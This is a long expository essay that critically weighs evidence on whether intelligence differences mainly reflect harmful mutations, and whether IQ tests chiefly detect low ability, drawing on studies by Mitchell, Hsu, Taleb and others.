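Kevin Mitchell published "The genetics of stupidity" on his blog, *Wiring the Brain*, in July 2012. Dobbs (2012), in *If Smart Is the Norm, Stupidity Gets More Interesting*, brought it to a wider audience that October. The argument goes like this:

1. People who are more alike genetically also have more similar test scores, so some genetic differences must affect intelligence.
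2. During human evolution, some mutations made their carriers more intelligent. Natural selection spread these mutations until everybody had them.
3. A mutation that everybody has can't explain why people differ.
4. New mutations keep arising. Most do nothing, but those that affect a well-adapted system are much more likely to harm it than to improve it.
5. People therefore differ in intelligence mainly because they carry different numbers of harmful mutations, or more and less serious ones.

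A brain depends on thousands of genes, so harmful mutations could be almost anywhere. Two people might have the same low score and no harmful mutation in common. Mitchell concluded that there may be no genes "for intelligence". He thought this was supported by the fact that searches for common genetic variants that affect intelligence had "come up empty". Dobbs counts two such variants found by 2012. One affects IQ only late in life, through Alzheimer's disease, and the other adds 1.29 points.

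Step 2 is the weakest. Selection may be incomplete, and it can't be completed for a variant that helps in some circumstances and does harm in others. It also acts only weakly on a variant whose effect is tiny. Mitchell himself called his evolutionary story speculative.

He later added to step 4 in a passage that appears in Marginal Revolution's *Observations on the heritability of intelligence* (2018). He argued that some traits are best at an intermediate value (body temperature would be an example), so a mutation could push them too high or too low. For intelligence, the best value is the highest possible, so new mutations will tend to lower it, and constant selection is needed just to keep it at its current level.

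Evolution may not have favoured the highest possible intelligence, though, because large brains use a lot of energy and make birth dangerous. Miller and Penke (2007), in *The evolution of human intelligence and the coefficient of additive genetic variance*, looked for signs of past selection in brain size, which, unlike IQ, has a true zero. Brain volume in their pooled scans averaged 1,261 cubic centimetres, with a standard deviation of 104, or 8.2% of the average. Genes accounted for about 89% of the variance, which gives a genetic spread of about 7.8% (8.2 times the square root of 0.89). The same figure for body weight ranges from 16% to 45%. A trait that depends on very many genes and has been under selection to increase should vary more than brain size does. Miller and Penke inferred from the low figure that selection had favoured average brains over large ones. They didn't conclude that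 average intelligence was best, since brain size correlates only about 0.42 with test scores and may be a poor proxy for them.

### General fitness and system integrity

Mitchell was drawing on an older idea, that *g* reflects the condition of the whole body. At a 1999 symposium, the evolutionary geneticist David Houle asked whether biological fitness, an individual's expected number of descendants, also has a general factor, which he called *f*. His paper is in *The Nature of Intelligence*, edited by Bock, Goode and Webb (2000).

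Houle imagined an animal that gathers food as a larva and uses it as an adult, partly to stay alive and partly to make eggs. If animals differ mostly in how they divide the food, long life will go with few eggs. If they differ mostly in how much food they gather, the animals that live long will also lay many eggs. Mutations seem to produce the second pattern. Houle and colleagues let mutations build up in fruit flies for 44 generations while shielding them from natural selection. They then compared six measures, including lifespan and fertility, and found that all the correlations were positive, from 0.45 to 0.88.

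So damage can produce a positive manifold without a general ability. But selection also removes damage. In fruit flies, new mutations that slow development almost always lower survival too, yet in a natural population speed of development and survival are practically uncorrelated. A general factor of damage could therefore be large or negligible in a given species, and Houle doubted that anyone could work out its history in humans, who are now sheltered from early death.

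Geoffrey Miller made a bolder prediction in Bock and colleagues' volume, that *f* would turn up in every wild species and that *g* would prove to be one part of it. He argued that the brain uses so many genes that mutations almost anywhere can impair it. People who preferred witty and articulate partners would then have been unknowingly choosing partners with few mutations. He also predicted that people who score higher on *g* will have fewer mutations in the genes concerned.

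The arithmetic behind such a factor is the same as for Thomson's dice. Suppose 1,000 equally common and equally harmful mutations can lower vocabulary, 1,000 can lower skill with block puzzles, and 500 of these are the same mutations. The genetic parts of the two abilities will then correlate at 0.5. The damage account is a theory of why people differ, but it doesn't settle whether the mutations weaken a single general ability or many separate processes that several tests use.

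Ian Deary's similar hypothesis, which he calls system integrity, is that some people's bodies, including their brains, are better built than others', and that a high test score is one sign of this. That would help explain why children who do well on mental tests tend to live longer. According to Slate Star Codex's *Myers' Race Car Versus The General Fitness Factor*, someone with an IQ of 115 is 20% more likely to reach 76 than someone with an IQ of 100. The essay also cites twin research in which genes explained 95% of the link between intelligence and lifespan.

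Genes could link intelligence to longer life without directly making the body healthier. A gene that raised intelligence might lengthen life by keeping people away from cigarettes and dangerous jobs, and a twin study would count that entire effect as genetic. A Slate Star Codex post therefore expressed hope that a project to test the intelligence of dogs would help, since dogs don't smoke or choose their own food. In 2016 Rosalind Arden and Mark Adams reported a general factor of intelligence in 68 border collies, but they did not examine the dogs' lifespans in that work.

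Taller people also score slightly higher on intelligence tests, on average. This may be another sign of general fitness, but it could also result from how people choose partners. If tall people often marry clever people, their children will tend to inherit both advantages, even if no gene affects both height and intelligence. When researchers modelled 7,905 twins and their relatives, choice of partner and genes that affect both traits contributed about equally to the genetic link between height and intelligence.

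### Crooked bodies

The best-known test of these ideas compares measurements of the left and right sides of people's bodies. The same genes build both sides, so small random differences between them, such as feet of unequal size, suggest that development was slightly disrupted. If the same sort of error affects the brain, people with less symmetrical bodies should score lower on intelligence tests.

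*Fluctuating asymmetry and psychometric intelligence* (Furlow, Armijo-Prewitt and colleagues, 1997) found, in two groups of undergraduates, that those with more symmetrical bodies tended to score higher on intelligence tests. It suggested that people inherit different degrees of vulnerability to stress during development, so that some of the heritability of IQ has nothing to do with genes for intelligence as such. *Intelligence tests with higher g-loadings show higher correlations with body symmetry* (Prokosch, Yeo and Miller, 2005) reports results from 78 young men who took several tests. Symmetry was most closely related to scores on the tests with the highest loadings on *g*, as one would expect if *g* itself is an index of sound development.

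The effect is smaller when the studies are pooled. Virginia Commonwealth University (2010) reports that George Banks and colleagues combined 14 studies of 1,871 people and estimated the correlation at between 0.12 and 0.20, which corresponds to between 1.4% and 4% of the variance in scores. Evidence on brain asymmetry, which ought to matter more than asymmetry in the feet, is no clearer. Among 636 Scots in their seventies, any link with intelligence depended on whether the researchers gave all brain regions equal weight or weighted them by size.

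Body symmetry is a noisy measure of how well development went, so the true relationship between development and intelligence may be stronger than the measured one. But noise can't explain all of the weakness. Slate Star Codex's *Things I Don't Understand About Genetics (A Non-Exhaustive List)* (2013) considers whether mutational load (a person's total burden of harmful mutations) could make whole genomes good or bad throughout. If load were the main influence on all these traits, the cleverest people would usually also be the healthiest, strongest and most symmetrical, but these correlations are mostly weak.

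Some developmental damage involves no mutations. Bruce Lanphear and colleagues pooled data on 1,333 children in 2005 and found that a rise in blood lead from 2.4 to 10 micrograms per decilitre was associated with a loss of 3.9 IQ points. Lead is a clear case in which stupidity has a cause and intelligence is what remains without it. But differences in lead exposure can't explain most of the variation among children who have all had very little.

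### Counting rare mutations

Symmetry is indirect evidence, but researchers can now examine DNA itself. Mitchell's main direct evidence in 2012 came from Ronald Yeo and colleagues (2011), who measured rare deletions, stretches of chromosome that are missing in a few people. People missing more DNA tended to have lower IQs, with a correlation of −0.30. But the sample was 74 adults with alcohol dependence, and with so few people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.08 to −0.49.

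Larger studies didn't replicate the result. Andrew MacLeod and colleagues (2012) found no association between intelligence and the total load of large, rare deletions and duplications in older British people. Andrew Bagshaw and colleagues (2013) found no such association in a New Zealand birth cohort.

Riccardo Marioni and colleagues (2014) tested Miller's prediction more directly. They counted rare protein-altering variants in 1,596 Scots who had taken intelligence tests at age 11 and again in their seventies. The count had no significant association with scores at either age. The simple version of the account, in which each additional mutation slightly lowers intelligence, failed this test.

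It is less serious for a more careful version. Most variants that alter a protein do little or no harm, so a raw count consists mostly of harmless ones. Marioni and colleagues also included any variant carried by up to 1% of people, and a variant that common has usually persisted for many generations without being removed by selection. The newest and worst mutations are much rarer, and their technology could detect only variants already on a list.

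Guillaume Huguet and colleagues (2021) had a better way to tell serious damage from harmless change. They used the fact that some genes, which geneticists call intolerant, almost never appear in large DNA databases with one of their two copies broken, presumably because people with a broken copy tend to be ill or have fewer children. Among 24,092 people, losing one copy of an intolerant gene was associated with an average drop of 2.6 IQ points, and having an extra copy with a drop of 0.8. Huguet and colleagues estimated that about 10,000 genes, around half of all protein-coding genes, lower intelligence when a copy is missing, but that fewer than 2% of these have a large effect.

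That fits Mitchell's account well. The genes involved are spread across the genome, few have much to do with intelligence in particular, and harm is measured by what selection has removed, not by the test scores.

Such damage is also found in healthy people, according to data from UK Biobank, a research project that holds DNA and health records from half a million British volunteers. Kimberley Kendall and colleagues (2017) analysed 152,000 of them. Volunteers with deletions or duplications of DNA known to raise the risk of conditions such as schizophrenia did worse on cognitive tests on average, even though they didn't have the conditions. Chia-Yen Chen and colleagues (2023) studied rare variants in the protein-coding DNA of 485,930 adults and identified eight genes in which such variants have large effects on cognitive function. Variants in some of these genes also cause developmental disorders.

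Inbreeding provides further evidence. Many harmful mutations do little damage as long as a person has one good copy of the gene, but children of related parents more often inherit two harmful copies. Peter Joshi and colleagues (2015) found that people with more matching stretches of DNA from both parents had lower general cognitive ability, in a set of studies covering 354,224 people. For children of first cousins, the effect on education was equivalent to ten months less schooling. Traits such as blood pressure showed no such effect. If mutations were as likely to raise intelligence as to lower it, inheriting two copies of them shouldn't consistently lower it.

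So step 4 of Mitchell's argument has held up, but the word "mainly" in step 5 is a problem, because a mutation can severely harm its carriers and still explain very little of the variation in a population. Suppose one person in 1,000 has a mutation that costs 15 IQ points, a full standard deviation. It accounts for only 0.1% of the differences in scores, since the other 999 people differ for other reasons. Daniel Weiner and colleagues (2023) estimated that all rare protein-coding variants together explain an average of 1.3% of the differences between people across 22 traits and diseases.

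Rare variants outside the coding regions also contribute. David Hill and colleagues (2018) compared relatives and strangers among about 20,000 people in Scotland, and concluded that variants which standard DNA chips detect poorly, many of them rare, explain over half of the genetic differences in intelligence. Their method relies on families, who share homes as well as DNA, so it may overstate the genetic part. Pierrick Wainschtein and colleagues (2025) instead used the complete genomes of 347,630 people. Across 34 traits, common variants accounted for an average of about 68% of the heritability estimated from relatives, and rare ones for about 20%. Intelligence may differ from the average trait, but it would have to differ a lot for rare mutations to be the main source of its heritability.

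### The common variants that turned up after all

When Mitchell wrote in 2012 that the search for common variants had found nothing, the studies he had in view typically involved a few thousand people, far too few to detect such weak effects. Slate Star Codex gives the example of a variant, found early on, that is worth 0.3 IQ points.

Larger samples changed this quickly. Jeanne Savage and colleagues (2018) found 205 regions of the genome associated with intelligence among 269,867 people. In the same year, James Lee and colleagues reported 1,271 variants associated with years of schooling in 1.1 million people, and a polygenic score based on this work predicted 7% to 10% of the differences in cognitive performance. Aysu Okbay and colleagues (2022) raised the number of variants for schooling to 3,952, using a sample of three million people. These scores partly reflect family advantages, since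 parents with more education pass those on along with their genes. The predictions get weaker when researchers compare siblings, but they don't disappear.

Mitchell therefore no longer has evidence for step 2. People differ in thousands of common variants that affect intelligence, so selection has not made nearly everyone alike except for rare damage.

At each of these places, one version of the DNA goes with slightly lower scores. A defender might call that version damaged, but this only relabels the scale, like counting wrong answers instead of right ones. If half the population has each version, it makes as much sense to call the higher-scoring version a small improvement. Calling something damage requires a standard besides the score, such as a broken protein or evidence that selection has been removing the variant. Rare mutations often meet that standard. For the common variant worth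 0.3 points, about a fifth of people in both Europe and Japan have two copies of the same version. Slate Star Codex takes this as a sign that neither version has had an overwhelming advantage for thousands of years.

The common variants don't count against one version of the account. Selection acts most strongly on variants with large effects, so the harmful ones that remain common should be those whose effects are too small for selection to have made them rare yet. An unknown share of the common variants may be mild damage of this kind.

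### The top and the bottom

If intelligence were freedom from rare, serious damage, the genetics of very low and very high scorers should differ. They do differ at the very bottom. Abraham Reichenberg and colleagues (2016) studied the brothers of Swedish men with intellectual disability. Brothers of men with mild disability scored below average, as expected if many small influences run in the family. But brothers of men with severe disability scored about average. Severe disability, then, usually comes from something that affects one brother and not the other, such as a new mutation or a birth injury.

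Nicholas Shakeshaft and colleagues (2015) studied high intelligence in a similar way, using data on 360,000 pairs of Swedish brothers and 9,000 pairs of twins. High intelligence ran in families about as much as the rest of the distribution would predict, with no sign of special causes. Together, the two results suggest that severe damage accounts for a small group at the bottom of the distribution, and that the same mixture of influences explains the differences among everyone else.

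In a study first published in 2015, Sarah Spain and colleagues compared the DNA of 1,409 people from roughly the top 0.03% of the intelligence range with that of 3,253 people from the general population. No single protein-altering variant was reliably more common in the high scorers, so there was no sign of a gene for genius. Among the weaker statistical signals, however, fewer rare variants than expected were linked to very high intelligence. Spain and colleagues thought this was consistent with rare variants being harmful more often than helpful. The result modestly supports Mitchell's view, though the study could not have detected small effects of individual variants.

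### A genome without harmful variants

The damage account has a ceiling at zero harmful variants, and a simple model shows how far above the average it might be. The following is an illustration, not an estimate. Suppose that people carry *L* harmful variants on average, that each variant is independent of the rest, and that each lowers intelligence by the same amount. Suppose also that nothing else affects intelligence. The number of variants per person then follows a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare, independent events such as misprints on a page. In this distribution the variance equals the average, so the standard deviation is √*L*. A person with no harmful variants is *L* variants better off than average, and in standard deviations that is

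*L* ÷ √*L* = √*L*

| Average number of variants (*L*) | Standard deviation | Distance of a flawless person above average | Chance of being flawless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3 | 3 standard deviations | about 1 in 8,100 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 standard deviations | about 1 in 10⁴³ |
| 1,000 | 32 | 32 standard deviations | about 1 in 10⁴³⁴ |

If people carry an average of *L* = 9 harmful variants, a city of a million has over a hundred residents with none, and the ceiling on intelligence is an IQ of about 145. If *L* is 1,000, nobody has ever come near the ceiling. The most intelligent of eight billion people would still carry about 800 harmful variants, four-fifths of the average, so it would be strange to describe that person's intelligence as an absence of damage.

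Slate Star Codex asks how neighbours could differ much in load unless one of them had lived next to a nuclear reactor. Under the model, a small difference in load is enough to produce a large difference in IQ. With an average of 1,000 variants, about two-thirds of people carry between 968 and 1,032 by the luck of inheritance. That 3% either way would be the whole difference between an IQ of 85 and an IQ of 115.

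Both simplifying assumptions make the ceiling too high. If harmful variants account for only a share *s* of the differences in scores, a flawless person is √(*L* × *s*) standard deviations above average. With *L* at 1,000, that is 22 standard deviations if *s* is one half, and 3.6 if *s* is 1.3%, the average that Weiner and colleagues found for rare coding variants. Unequal effects also lower the ceiling. If 990 of an average person's 1,000 variants each do a tenth as much harm as each of the other ten, a flawless person is about 24 standard deviations above average instead of 32, because the ten serious variants create much of the spread between people but only a small part of the total harm.

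Stephen Hsu, a physicist at Michigan State University, made a similar calculation seriously. In *On the genetic architecture of intelligence and other quantitative traits* (2014), he suggested that roughly 10,000 genetic variants, most of them moderately rare and harmful, cause the normal variation in cognitive ability. In an article for *Nautilus* magazine that year, he wrote that a person with the better version of each might be about 100 standard deviations above average, with an IQ of over 1,000.

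The figure comes from the same kind of arithmetic, adjusted for variants common enough that people often have two copies. With *N* variants, each at frequency *p*, the distance is √(2*Np* ÷ (1 − *p*)). For 10,000 variants, the distance is 47 standard deviations if each harmful version has a frequency of 10%, and 100 if the frequency is one third. An IQ of 1,000 has no defined meaning, but Hsu's main claim is that human genetic variation could produce people far more capable than anyone who has lived.

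The calculation assumes that the effects of variants keep adding up. They do seem to add up fairly well within the ordinary range, and Hsu relied on this. But everyone in the data is within a few standard deviations of the average, and the extrapolation goes ten or twenty times as far. Removing harmful variants might eventually stop helping, much as removing noise from a bad phone line does. Each source of noise removed lets the listener make out a few more words, but once every word is clear, removing the remaining hiss adds nothing. Data from people who still carry hundreds of harmful variants couldn't show whether this happens.

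Hsu replies that animal and plant breeders have already moved traits many standard deviations beyond the original range. Modern hens lay nearly an egg a day, far more than their wild ancestors. This shows that a trait can go well past what anyone has seen in nature. However, breeders could check the result in every generation and discard the sickly birds, whereas Hsu's figure is an estimate of the final result without those checks. Breeding for a single trait can also harm health, and chickens bred for rapid growth often have leg and heart problems.

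The biologist PZ Myers argued against Hsu that if 10,000 genes affect intelligence, they must also affect much else. He compared selecting them all for intelligence to choosing every part of a car for speed, which would produce a car that nobody could drive safely. According to Slate Star Codex, this argument is plausible but the evidence goes against it. People with high IQs tend to live longer, be fitter and have less heart disease, which is the opposite of what we would expect from a trade-off. If much of the variation in intelligence is due to damage, removing the damage should help the whole body.

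That is a good answer for an IQ of 150, since many people have had one and been perfectly healthy, but it is much weaker for the far end of Hsu's scale. The same essay describes ten hypothetical genes that each protect the heart but could be switched to favour intelligence instead. Someone with one gene switched still has nine protecting the heart and may never notice the loss, but Hsu's ideal person would have all ten switched, leaving none to protect it.

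## Whether intelligence tests mainly detect low ability

No existing test could measure the ability of Hsu's ideal person. If ordinary tests are good only at detecting low ability, as the low-end account holds, they stop measuring well at a much lower level than that.

The first modern intelligence test was designed more or less to detect low ability. In 1904 the French government set up a commission on the schooling of children who could not cope in ordinary classes, and the psychologist Alfred Binet was a member. He didn't trust teachers to choose these children, since a teacher might simply want to get rid of a troublemaker. In 1905 he and the physician Théodore Simon published thirty tasks in order of difficulty, from following a lighted match with one's eyes to explaining the difference between two abstract words. To decide which children needed special schooling, an examiner didn't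 need to know which of the others was cleverest.

A purpose like this affects which levels of ability a test measures precisely. In Rasch's model, the information that a question gives about someone's ability is *P* × (1 − *P*), where *P* is the person's chance of answering correctly. If the question's difficulty matches the person's ability, *P* is 0.5 and the information is 0.25. For someone whose ability is three units higher, *P* is 0.95 and the information falls to about 0.045, so an examiner would need five or six such questions to learn as much. A test made only of easy questions would therefore mainly distinguish among people of low ability, as the low-end account claims.

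The remedy is to add harder questions. Lewis Terman, a psychologist at Stanford University, extended Binet's scale upwards in 1916, and in the 1920s he used it to find gifted children in California. Modern tests are still imprecise at the very top. If scores follow a bell curve, only about three of the 2,020 people in the WAIS-5 norm sample would score above 145. About three would also score below 55, so the publisher has equally few people for comparison at the bottom.

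### A link that exists only at the bottom

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader who writes about risk, made the best-known modern version of the claim. In *IQ is largely a pseudoscientific swindle* (2019), he writes that IQ "mostly measures extreme unintelligence", meaning learning difficulties, and to a lesser extent a narrow kind of intelligence that suits exam-takers and paper shufflers. He calls it a measure "via negativa", a theological term for describing God by what God is not.

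Psychologists usually answer such doubts with correlations between IQ and success in life. Taleb replies that a correlation is misleading when the relationship isn't a straight line. If two things go together over only half of the range, he says, their correlation will be about 90% rather than 50%.

His arithmetic is nearly right. Suppose IQ follows a bell curve, and some outcome, such as skill at a job, rises steadily with IQ up to 85 and is flat above that, with no luck involved. About 16% of people score below 85, and the other 84% all do equally well. If IQ is measured in standard deviations and the slope below 85 is 1, the average slope is 0.159 (1 for 15.9% of people and 0 for everyone else). Because IQ follows a bell curve, its covariance with the outcome equals this average slope. The outcome has a standard deviation of 0.262, so the correlation is 0.159 ÷ 0.262, or about 0.61.

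| Outcome stops rising at an IQ of | Share of people on the slope | Standard deviation of the outcome | Correlation with IQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 2.3% | 0.075 | 0.30 |
| 85 | 15.9% | 0.262 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 50% | 0.584 | 0.86 |

A few extra IQ points help fewer than one person in six, but a researcher who saw only the 0.61 might think they help everybody.

The calculation also limits Taleb's argument. Its correlations are the highest possible for each bend, because luck would lower them. If a study finds a correlation of 0.5, an outcome of this shape must keep rising up to an IQ of at least 80. Learning difficulties in the bottom 2% alone could produce a correlation of no more than 0.30.

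An outcome that is flat up to an IQ of 115 and rises only above that also correlates at 0.61 with IQ. So researchers can't tell from the size of a correlation which end of the scale it comes from. They have to check whether, among people who all score above the supposed bend, those with higher IQs still do better.

### Above the average

Correlations are weaker in samples that cover a narrower range of values, such as Thurstone's university students. If IQ and income have a straight-line relationship and correlate at 0.5 in the whole population, they correlate at only about 0.33 among people with above-average IQs, and also among people with above-average incomes.

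Taleb reprinted charts of IQ against income and wealth from an American survey, drew a line across them at $40,000, and remarked that above the line there was mostly noise. In *Nassim Taleb is still wrong about IQ*, a hostile reply, Carl points out that this line separates people by wealth or income, when Taleb needed to separate them by IQ to test his claim that the tests mainly detect low ability. Jonatan Pallesen fitted a flexible curve to the same charts and found no sign that it flattened.

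Taleb has a better example in deaths from motor accidents in Australia, which fall as IQ rises but level off above 100. Perhaps average ability is enough to avoid most fatal crashes. But one outcome doesn't show that others follow the same pattern.

*Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?* (Brown, Wai and Chabris, 2021) found no threshold above which a higher score stopped helping. It used four long-running studies of 48,558 people in the United States and Britain who had taken ability tests when young. It tested whether a straight line or a curve better described the relationship between their scores and their results in education, work, health and social life. On average, IQ explained between 0.2% and 25.6% of the differences in an outcome. Allowing for a curve typically explained another 0.1%, and the larger curves mostly did not recur across the studies.

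Taleb says this settles the argument in his favour, because IQ explained almost nothing about education, occupation or income, "in spite of the circularity". The charge of circularity is partly fair for education, since people get degrees largely by passing more tests. According to Carl, Taleb supports his reading with a table in which IQ leaves 83% to 100% of the variance unexplained above and below certain scores.

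In an example Carl gives from the table, IQ explains about 26% of the differences in the whole sample, but only 7% among people below 100 and 12% among people above it. Splitting the sample narrows the range of IQ in each group, which is enough to make both figures lower than the overall one. The table below compares the real figures with those that a straight line and a line with a bend at 100 would give if each explained 26% overall.

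| | Explained below 100 | Explained above 100 | Explained overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 11% | 11% | 26% |
| Bend at 100 | 37% | 0% | 26% |
| Real figures | 7% | 12% | 26% |

The actual figures are close to the straight line, and their small differences from it count against Taleb's claim. If IQ mostly measured low ability, it should have explained far more below 100 than above.

He has a stronger case about how much IQ explains, which is a separate question. Even if IQ explains 26% of the variance, about three-quarters of the differences come from something else. If you picked two people at random and bet on the one with the higher IQ, you would win about two times in three if IQ explained 26% of the variance, and about 51 times in 100 if it explained 0.2%.

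Clearer Thinking, a website that offers psychological tests, compared low, average and high IQ groups in its own data and also found only negligible differences in how well IQ predicted most outcomes. This adds little to Brown and colleagues' result, because the relationships between IQ and these outcomes were very weak and Carl suspects that the test was too easy for the most able people.

*Understanding the functional form of the relationship between childhood cognitive ability* reports a curved relationship between ability and debt, in which people of average ability owed the most and those with low or high ability owed the least. A single correlation would miss this pattern almost entirely. Wealth departed from a straight line mostly at the two extremes, and most people in between followed the line.

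### The top 1% and the top earners

People often accept that IQ matters up to about 120 but doubt that it matters beyond that. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which the psychologist Julian Stanley founded in 1971, followed children who had done exceptionally well in mathematics. Tests designed for their age were too easy to compare them, because they got nearly everything right. Stanley therefore gave them the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam for 17-year-olds.

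Carl reports that researchers divided the participants who had scored in the top 1% at age 13 into quarters by score. Those in the top quarter were more likely than those in the bottom quarter to get a doctorate, file a patent, publish scientific work, and have an income at the 95th percentile. The gap in scores between these two quarters was small. If the scores had been IQs on a bell curve, the bottom quarter would have lain between about 135 and 136.5, and the top quarter would have begun at about 142.

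This is hard to reconcile with a threshold at 120. But the scores were for mathematics, which has a group factor of its own, so the study doesn't show how much of the difference was due to *g*. A very high score at 13 can also lead to better teaching or encouragement, which may explain some of the participants' later success.

Inventors provide similar evidence from a whole population. *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (Terviö, 2023) cites work on Finnish men who took a military test of pattern puzzles. About 7% of those with the top score became inventors, compared with less than 1% of those below the median. Score differences therefore matter a good deal for patents in the upper half, but can't matter much in the lower half, where almost nobody has one. Carl says that Taleb's claim has to be reversed for scientific achievement, and that IQ mostly measures extreme intelligence.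 That goes too far as a claim about the test, but it describes this outcome well.

The evidence about money looked different at first. *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) compared the pay of 59,000 Swedish men with their scores on a compulsory military test. Average ability rose strongly with pay until about €60,000 a year. Above that it stayed level at the equivalent of an IQ of 115, and the top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them in pay. There was a similar but weaker plateau in the most prestigious jobs. Differences in prestige between jobs such as accountant, doctor, judge and member of parliament were unrelated to ability (Linköping University, 2023).

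Keuschnigg and colleagues sorted men by pay and then looked at their ability, so their result doesn't establish that ability stops mattering above 115, as many readers concluded. Sorting men by ability first can give a different answer. Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* explains the researchers' reasoning with a model by Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu. In the model, early luck brings further success, and moderately able people so outnumber the most able that the lucky ones among them make up much of the top group.

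A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this works. Of 1,000 very able people, 600 get good jobs. Of 9,000 fairly able people, 2,700 do. One in twenty of the people with good jobs then gets lucky and ends up with enormous pay, which makes 30 of the very able and 135 of the fairly able. The very able make up 18% of both the people with good jobs and the people with enormous pay, so the top earners are no more able on average than people with good jobs overall. But a very able person is still twice as likely as a fairly able one to end up with enormous pay (3% compared with 1.5%).

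The Swedish plateau hasn't appeared in Finland or Norway. Bernt Bratsberg, Ole Rogeberg and Marko Terviö studied more than 350,000 men in each country, as Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024) reports. The top 1% of earners scored one standard deviation higher than men with median earnings, and ability rose faster towards the top of the earnings distribution. The low-end account is still partly right, because hardly any of the lowest scorers were among the top earners, while some high scorers earned very little.

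In the Finnish data, Terviö found that men's earnings rose very steeply across the lowest few percentiles of test scores, then in almost a straight line from the 15th percentile to the 90th, and slightly faster after that. Taleb would expect the steep rise at the bottom, but he would also expect earnings to level off after it, and they did not.

Terviö could not explain why Sweden was different, but he offered two guesses. Swedish men took the test before their service began and Finnish men took it after, so some future high earners in Sweden may not have tried very hard. Top earners may also take part of their income as company profits, which the two countries may have counted differently.

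### Stronger correlations among low scorers

Even if scores still predict success among high scorers, the general factor could be mainly a feature of low ability. In 1927 Spearman suggested that tests correlate more strongly among people with low *g* than among those with high *g*. Psychologists call this Spearman's law of diminishing returns. Douglas Detterman and Mark Daniel revived the idea in 1989, when they divided people who had taken Wechsler tests into ability groups. The tests correlated about twice as strongly in the lowest group as in the highest.

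That seems to favour the view that the tests mainly detect a deficit. When an office has a bad internet connection, video calls, searches and backups are all slow. When the connection is good, each depends on its own software, so knowing that the calls work well doesn't help predict how well the backups work. Similarly, a fault in some central mental process might lower all of a person's scores. Among people without the fault, scores would depend on separate strengths, and the general factor would be much weaker.

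But theories without a central fault make the same prediction. In process overlap theory, for example, weak executive processes hide people's other skills. *Do Cognitive–Achievement Relations Vary by General Ability Level?* describes a version of Spearman's view in which *g* contributes less to the other abilities the more of it a person has. High scorers may also specialise, with one spending years on mathematics and another on languages. Harmful variants would also have this effect if a few serious ones lowered every ability in a small group of the lowest scorers.

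The difference is often modest as well. Sorjonen, Madison and Melin (2021), in *Diminishing returns as a function of the association between within-individual average performance*, cite results from 10,535 Irish schoolchildren. Researchers divided the children by verbal reasoning score. A single factor explained 43.6% of the variation on seven other tests among the low scorers and 36.2% among the high scorers. Dividing the children by spatial or numerical ability gave gaps of about the same size. The general factor is slightly weaker among the more able children, but still present.

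Other studies have had mixed results. Arden and Plomin (2007), in *Scant evidence for Spearman's law of diminishing returns in middle childhood*, tested British twins at seven, nine and ten. The general factor explained more of the variation in scores among the less able children at every age, but most of the differences were small enough to be due to chance. *Sources of Artifacts in SLODR Detection* describes a meta-analysis (a study that pools earlier ones) that confirmed the overall tendency, although only slightly more than half of the individual studies supported it directly.

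Some of the effect may come from tests that are too easy. If the best people all score 38, 39 or 40 out of 40, the remaining differences between them come mostly from careless mistakes, and their scores on two such tests will hardly correlate, however strongly their abilities do. Those tests would then mainly detect low ability, and adding harder questions would fix that.

Illness, lack of motivation or trouble with the language can also lower all of a person's scores, even if their ability is not low. Sorjonen and Melin (2020), in *Diminishing returns as a function of disturbance*, simulated people whose test results were lowered to different degrees by such disturbances. The general factor was stronger among low scorers, as Spearman predicted. A child with flu may do badly at both vocabulary and block puzzles on the same morning, and the two scores then agree for a reason unrelated to the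 child's ability when well.

Newer methods look for signs such as a long tail of low values in people's estimated *g*, and scores that scatter more widely around *g* among people with higher *g*. These methods don't require dividing people into groups. Sorjonen and colleagues looked for these two signs in intelligence tests, reaction times, incomes and Olympic decathlon results. The more that people with better average results also had more uneven ones, the more likely one sign was and the less likely the other. The two signs appeared together in only about 1% of 2,469 subsamples, after weighting for size. The diminishing returns may therefore be an artifact, or these methods may be bad at finding them.

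### The slowest responses

Another finding makes intelligence look even more like an absence of stupidity. In 1990, Gerald Larson and David Alderton gave young adults a reaction-time task, ranked each person's responses from fastest to slowest, and correlated the response times at each rank with intelligence. The slowest responses predicted intelligence best and the fastest predicted it least well, a pattern psychologists now call the worst performance rule.

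Suppose one person's five responses take 280, 290, 300, 310 and 320 thousandths of a second, and another's take 285, 300, 320, 400 and 600. Their fastest responses are nearly equal, but the second person is sometimes much slower. The rule is not confined to speed. *A test of the diffusion model explanation for the worst performance rule* (Dutilh, Vandekerckhove and colleagues, 2017) mentions a study in which people tried to remember several lists of words. People's scores on their worst list predicted IQ better than their scores on their best list.

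Schubert (2019), in *A meta-analysis of the worst performance rule*, pooled 23 sets of data from 3,767 people. Intelligence correlated at −0.18 with people's fastest responses, −0.28 with their average ones and −0.33 with their slowest (the correlations are negative because cleverer people take less time). In terms of variance, that is about 3% for the fastest and 11% for the slowest. Two-thirds of the increase came between the fastest responses and the average. Schubert therefore suggested calling it the "not-best performance" rule, according to *The Worst Performance Rule, or the Not-Best Performance Rule?*

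Her other results fit poorly with a deficit reading. If the general factor came from a limit that holds some people back, the rule should be strongest for tests of general intelligence and among less able people. But it was no stronger for tests of general intelligence, and it was weaker among less able people.

The most popular explanation is that less intelligent people's attention wanders more often. *A Differential–Developmental Model (DDM)* suggests that their lapses also last longer. When they happen to be looking as the signal appears, they respond as quickly as anyone.

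Löffler, Frischkorn and colleagues (2021), in *Do Attentional Lapses Account for the Worst Performance Rule?*, tested this with 85 adults who sorted digits by size or by whether they were odd. They interrupted each person about 90 times to ask whether their mind was on the task. They also measured brain activity and how steadily people could tap to a metronome. No single measure of lapses explained much of the rule, but a combination of them explained all of it. In data from several hundred American students, reports of mind-wandering explained very little. The correlations also weakened again among roughly the slowest 15% of responses, so extreme lapses can't explain why slow responses are informative.

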